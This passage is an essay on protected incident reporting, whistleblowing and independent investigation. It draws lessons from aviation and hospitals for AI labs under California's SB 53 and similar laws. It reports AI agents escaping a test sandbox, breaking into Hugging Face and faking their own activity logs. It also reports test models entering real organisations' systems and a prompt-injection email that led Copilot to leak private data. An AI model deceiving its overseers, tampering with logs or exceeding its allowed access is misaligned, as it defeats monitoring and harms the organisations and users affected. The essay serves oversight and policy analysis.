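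Directors can also be sued for failing to look for danger. Three people died in a 2015 listeria outbreak linked to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's case proceed because the complaint suggested that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. AI lab directors who never ask about dangerous test results could face a similar claim.

The rule suits AI accidents less well than bad investments. Shareholders choose to take a risk and can spread their money across many companies, but people hurt by an AI model may never have used it. They should be compensated even if the lab kept careful records. Strict liability would still require the lab to pay them, and courts could use the records only to decide whether an executive deserves personal punishment.

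## Protected reporting and independent investigation

Investigators can judge a decision by its records only if people wrote down what went wrong. People who expect punishment for a mistake often keep it to themselves. Aviation regulators have worked on this problem for 50 years, partly through protected reporting, which shields people from punishment for errors they report, within stated limits.

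### How pilots report their mistakes

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same terrain. United had warned its own pilots about the approach, but TWA's pilots had received no warning.

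The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, began collecting the reports instead through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can also use it.

A pilot who mishears an instruction and climbs above the assigned altitude has ten days to send NASA a report. NASA stamps the date on a strip with the pilot's name and sends it back as proof of filing. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may phone the pilot with questions. They then remove anything that could identify the pilot and add the report to a public database. If they spot a hazard, such as two runways with confusing signs, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

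The FAA may still learn of the mistake from radar. It can then put a violation on the pilot's record, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot reported in time, the mistake was inadvertent and the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the past five years. Crimes, accidents and mistakes that show a pilot isn't competent to fly don't qualify. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

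NASA can't make anyone act on a warning. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Federal investigators found that existing safety data covering just over three years included 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport. In 85 cases they came much closer. The FAA had access to data showing the danger but had not moved the helicopter route.

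### Denmark's 2001 law

Danish air traffic controllers used to report far fewer near-misses than Swedish ones. In 2000 the head of their association explained on national television that the law discouraged reporting, because controllers could be punished for the mistakes they reported. Parliament changed the law the following year.

Denmark now required controllers and pilots to report incidents, and the authorities could punish them for staying silent. In return, anyone who reported within 72 hours was safe from punishment for the mistake, unless it had led to an accident or involved sabotage, alcohol or drugs. Officials could be punished for revealing a reporter's identity.

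Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the first year after. Reports of aircraft getting too close to each other rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

Flying over Denmark almost certainly didn't become three times as dangerous in a year. Aircraft could even have come too close less often. If there had been 90 such incidents before the law and controllers reported one in six, Naviair would have received 15 reports. If there were 60 afterwards and controllers reported three in four, it would have received 45.

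For the same reason, the figures can't show that the law prevented accidents. NASA received about 400 reports a month in its system's early years and now receives around 100,000 a year, partly because airlines forward reports from their own programmes. Flying became much safer over that period, but aircraft, collision warnings and pilot training improved too. The increase shows only that people are more willing to report or have more to report. To find out whether the reports made flying safer, researchers would have to look at what airlines and regulators changed in response.

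### Investigating crashes without assigning blame

Under international aviation rules, the only purpose of an official crash investigation is to prevent another crash. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine anyone, suspend a licence or bring charges. It uses technical staff from the airline and the manufacturer because they understand the aircraft best. The NTSB excludes those companies' lawyers and insurers, and it writes the conclusions itself.

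American law bars anyone suing over a crash from using the board's report as evidence, but courts can admit the investigators' separate factual reports, and lawyers can question the investigators about what they saw. The board can't release cockpit recordings to the public, though it can publish transcripts of the relevant parts, and a judge can give the lawyers in a case access to more. Prosecutors can run their own investigation, and the FBI takes over if the crash looks like a deliberate crime.

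A pilot who survives a crash still has reasons to be careful about what to say, even though the accident investigation board doesn't punish people. Researchers can't easily measure how much more witnesses reveal when they don't face punishment from the board, since most countries with safe airlines follow the same international rules. But keeping the investigation separate from lawsuits lets families sue an airline while investigators look for the cause.

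### Hospitals that admit mistakes

In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when poor care had hurt them. The hospitals continued to fight claims when they thought the care had been reasonable, and used what they learned to prevent similar injuries.

Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared claims before and after the programme began. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits and stays, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 on the same measure. The average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000. But malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of this period, so the programme may not explain the whole decline.

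Kachalia and colleagues later compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programmes with hospitals that didn't. New claims and legal costs improved at some of the four, and liability didn't get worse at any of them. These results are less impressive than Michigan's, but they count against the common fear that honesty will lead to many more lawsuits.

Apology laws are a weaker version of the same idea. In 39 states, patients suing a doctor can't use some or all of what the doctor said in an apology as evidence. Most of these laws protect expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault. Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi studied claims against most of the country's doctors in one specialty and found that the laws made little difference to surgeons. Other doctors became more likely to be sued, and the average payment rose.

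One explanation is that patients often know when surgery has gone wrong but may not realise that a doctor missed a diagnosis. Patients can learn from an apology that they have a reason to sue, even if the apology can't be used in court. An earlier study by Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu was more favourable, finding faster settlements and smaller payments after severe injuries.

The victim of an AI accident may also not know whose model caused it. If a lab admits responsibility, a law that only bars the admission as evidence will not stop the victim from suing. Michigan's hospitals accepted that they would have to compensate some patients and tried to do so sooner and with fewer lawyers. They could do this partly because they employed their doctors and insured themselves, so individual surgeons didn't have to pay.

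### Two ways to encourage disclosure

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab makes a serious mistake in a safety test. The engineer expects to lose 10 units by reporting it, or 40 if they hide it and somebody finds out. Staying silent is the better choice for them if the chance of discovery is below 25%. Protection that cuts the loss from reporting to 2 lowers that threshold to 5%, so an engineer who faces a 10% chance of discovery would now report. They would also report without protection if outside checks raised the chance of discovery to 30%.

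A disclosure rule can therefore work by making disclosure less damaging to the person who reports or by making mistakes harder to hide. A harsher penalty for the original mistake does neither, as in the earlier example of the lab chief who hid instead of testing. It may even make the engineer more afraid to report.

### California's first year of incident reports

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires a lab to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

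The law makes reporting slightly less risky for a lab because the public can't obtain the reports through a records request. But reporting doesn't give the lab immunity, and officials can pass a report on to other agencies. The law also makes concealment harder by banning misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that blacks out parts of a published safety document must also explain why and keep the full version for five years.

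The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million before the California Legislature's amendments. If reporting an incident would delay a launch and cost a lab $50 million, the fine alone wouldn't persuade the lab to report, even if the state were certain to find out.

The law's first big test was the break-in at Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the emergency services office told state lawmakers on August 10 that the incident had not met the threshold for a report. He said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed their incidents voluntarily, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

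Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require physical injury, death or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage). The break-in caused none of these. But the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, so there was at least an argument that OpenAI had to tell the state.

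California's AI law excludes safety evaluations only from its deception category, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit the deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The state could still have decided that the deception didn't raise the risk of catastrophe enough to require a report, but it hasn't published its reasoning. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the August hearing, omits the deception category from its summary of what labs must report.

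The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A lab that trains a dangerous model more efficiently could fall outside it.

Nobody can yet say how many reports labs have filed. At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any had arrived, and he discussed OpenAI's case without giving a number. She said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual summary as due on January 1, 2027. A count of zero would be hard to interpret because labs might have had no serious incidents, hidden some, or had incidents that the definition doesn't cover.

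Labs must also follow their own published safety frameworks. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if OpenAI found its framework unclear, it should have clarified it before the release. California's attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Mission Local reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in.

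In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had opposed the stricter bill that preceded SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. A company that has already had to admit its own mistakes has an obvious interest in making its rivals do the same.

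New York and the European Union have their own rules. The European law only requires labs to report "without undue delay", and the deadlines come from a voluntary code that explains how labs can follow the law.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Largest fine | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
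| EU AI Act | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2026 |

A lab with a turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of €600 million, so it would have much more reason to report in Europe than in California. But three days after an accident, a lab may not know what happened, and if the report is due that soon, staff who fear being wrong will write as little as they can. California lets a lab amend its first report when it learns more, which should make an early, incomplete report less risky.

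Disclosure can help other labs even when the law doesn't require it. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that the company went through 141,000 of its own test logs after OpenAI announced the break-in. It found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations because someone had mistakenly connected a test to the internet. United's 1974 warning could have helped TWA in a similar way.

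### Whistleblowers

Labs will find it harder to hide an incident if their staff can safely report it. SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The ban covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Employees need reasonable grounds to believe what they report, but they are protected even if they turn out to be wrong.

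If the employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge deciding whether to block a dismissal while the case is pending must also consider whether the dismissal would frighten other staff into silence. Large labs must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and tell officers and directors about reports every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report.

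SB 53's main protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who works on something else and happens to discover a hidden incident has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, whom labs often use to test models, but lawmakers removed them. The law also doesn't include outside evaluators among the people an employee can safely tell. It is therefore unclear whether SB 53 would have protected Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, for talking to METR.

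Jacob Coxon, the best-known AI whistleblower of the autumn, wouldn't have benefited much from the law. He resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI on pre-training, the first main stage of building a model. His resignation letter had more than 100 million views on X within days and united three senators behind one bill, according to *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026). A House Democrat said lawmakers should "act with urgency" in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

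Coxon was due to testify to the New York City Council on October 5, alongside representatives of AI companies. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to appear. Coxon had warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control, which anyone can debate using public evidence. But if a lab hid a failed test, outsiders might never learn of it unless someone reported it. SB 53 protects that kind of report if it goes to the right authority, but not if it is posted on X.

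Anonymity offers less protection in AI than in aviation. NASA can protect a pilot who reports a missed altitude by removing the pilot's name, because thousands of other pilots could have written the report. If only four people at a lab saw a test result, their manager can probably guess who reported it. California's annual summary will leave out companies' names, but with so few frontier labs, readers may still work out which one had an unusual incident. Lab employees therefore depend more on the ban on retaliation, and on courts that enforce it quickly.

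### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about the model, including its known limitations and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and keep it up to date. They would lose the protection if they acted recklessly or committed fraud.

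The bill would mainly encourage developers to disclose how a product works, whereas aviation reporting programs protect people who disclose a particular mistake. As with the Illinois bill, a developer that published the right documents could keep its protection after a careless error. A doctor who relied on the model would still be liable. That gives the doctor a reason to read the documentation, but it puts the blame on someone who can't fix the model.

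The FAA's programme for airlines is a closer model for AI labs. An airline that inadvertently breaks a safety rule can avoid a fine if it stops the violation at once, reports it promptly and before the FAA finds out, and agrees on a lasting fix. Under a similar rule, OpenAI couldn't have earned protection by announcing the Hugging Face break-in after the victim had gathered evidence, but it might have earned some by reporting the earlier message boards as soon as staff noticed them.

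Such a programme can protect reckless conduct. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required crack inspections on 46 aircraft. It kept flying them for days afterwards, on 1,451 more flights, yet an FAA supervisor who was friendly with the airline let it use the disclosure programme. Two FAA inspectors exposed this, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

Defenders of protected reporting can fairly reply that the rules already excluded what Southwest did. The programme required an airline to stop the violation, and NASA's system covers honest errors but not deliberate ones. Protection for a report also needn't cover anything the reporter leaves out or lies about. But a regulator that depends on companies for information may be reluctant to enforce these limits by accusing them of recklessness.

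Honest error is also harder to distinguish from recklessness when judging a lab's chief executive than when judging a pilot. A pilot who climbs too high has usually made a slip, while a chief executive who releases a model despite worrying test results has done so deliberately and may have had weeks to think about it. Protection therefore suits lab staff who misread an alert or set up a test badly. The on-call staff who advised OpenAI to continue its test on June 27 might explain their reasons more freely if they knew they wouldn't lose their jobs for doing so. A chief executive shouldn't get the same protection for a reckless release just by reporting it afterwards.

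### Protecting outside testers

Outsiders can find problems that nobody inside a lab wants to report, but they take legal risks when they look. A researcher who tries to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice may break the company's terms of use. The company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that labs promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws, or suspend their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

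This kind of protection makes concealment harder, because a lab can't be sure that it will be the only one to find a flaw, but it doesn't make it easier for the lab's own staff to admit one. Criminals may also claim to be researchers, so testers should have to avoid harming users and give the lab a chance to fix a dangerous flaw before publishing it. Outside testers can usually reach only models that a lab has released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face included an internal research prototype, which the public couldn't have tested.

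### Finding the root cause

On July 28, a week after OpenAI announced the break-in, METR proposed a way to investigate such internal incidents. It wants labs to keep a systematic log of cases where agents act against people's intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 cases across four companies in a report that May, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

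Investigators would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active, and whether agents worked together or tried to deceive anyone. They would then look for the cause in the model's training. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, a lab would retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

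The proposal would make concealment harder if labs had to accept it. Unlike the Gujarat auditors, METR doesn't depend for its income on the companies it checks. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, according to its *Updates* page. But labs can still refuse an investigation, or set limits like those OpenAI set on the Hugging Face inquiry.

METR's questions are mostly about why agents misbehave. A crash investigator would also ask why the people in charge missed the warnings, and whether their training, workload or deadlines contributed.

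Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say no government agency now has both the authority and the expertise to investigate. They want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in groups such as METR to help. A body modelled on the NTSB could interview engineers without threatening to punish them, and a lab couldn't choose which weeks the investigators examined. Congress would have to decide how much of the body's work courts could use. If victims could use none of it, they might never be able to prove whose model had hurt them. The compromise used in aviation, which keeps the official conclusions out of lawsuits but allows many of the facts, would avoid that problem.

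Investigators will also need developers to preserve evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep agents' activity logs, along with information about the system and the tools it used, and give them to investigators on request. It cites a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let testers extract a user's private information by sending an email with hidden instructions. An investigator who saw the assistant's final answer but not the email might blame the model and miss the attack.

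AI agents as well as staff might tamper with these records, since OpenAI's agents had already faked some of theirs. METR argued in October that labs should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems. In practice, a lab would need to copy its logs to a place where neither its agents nor the employees under investigation could change them.
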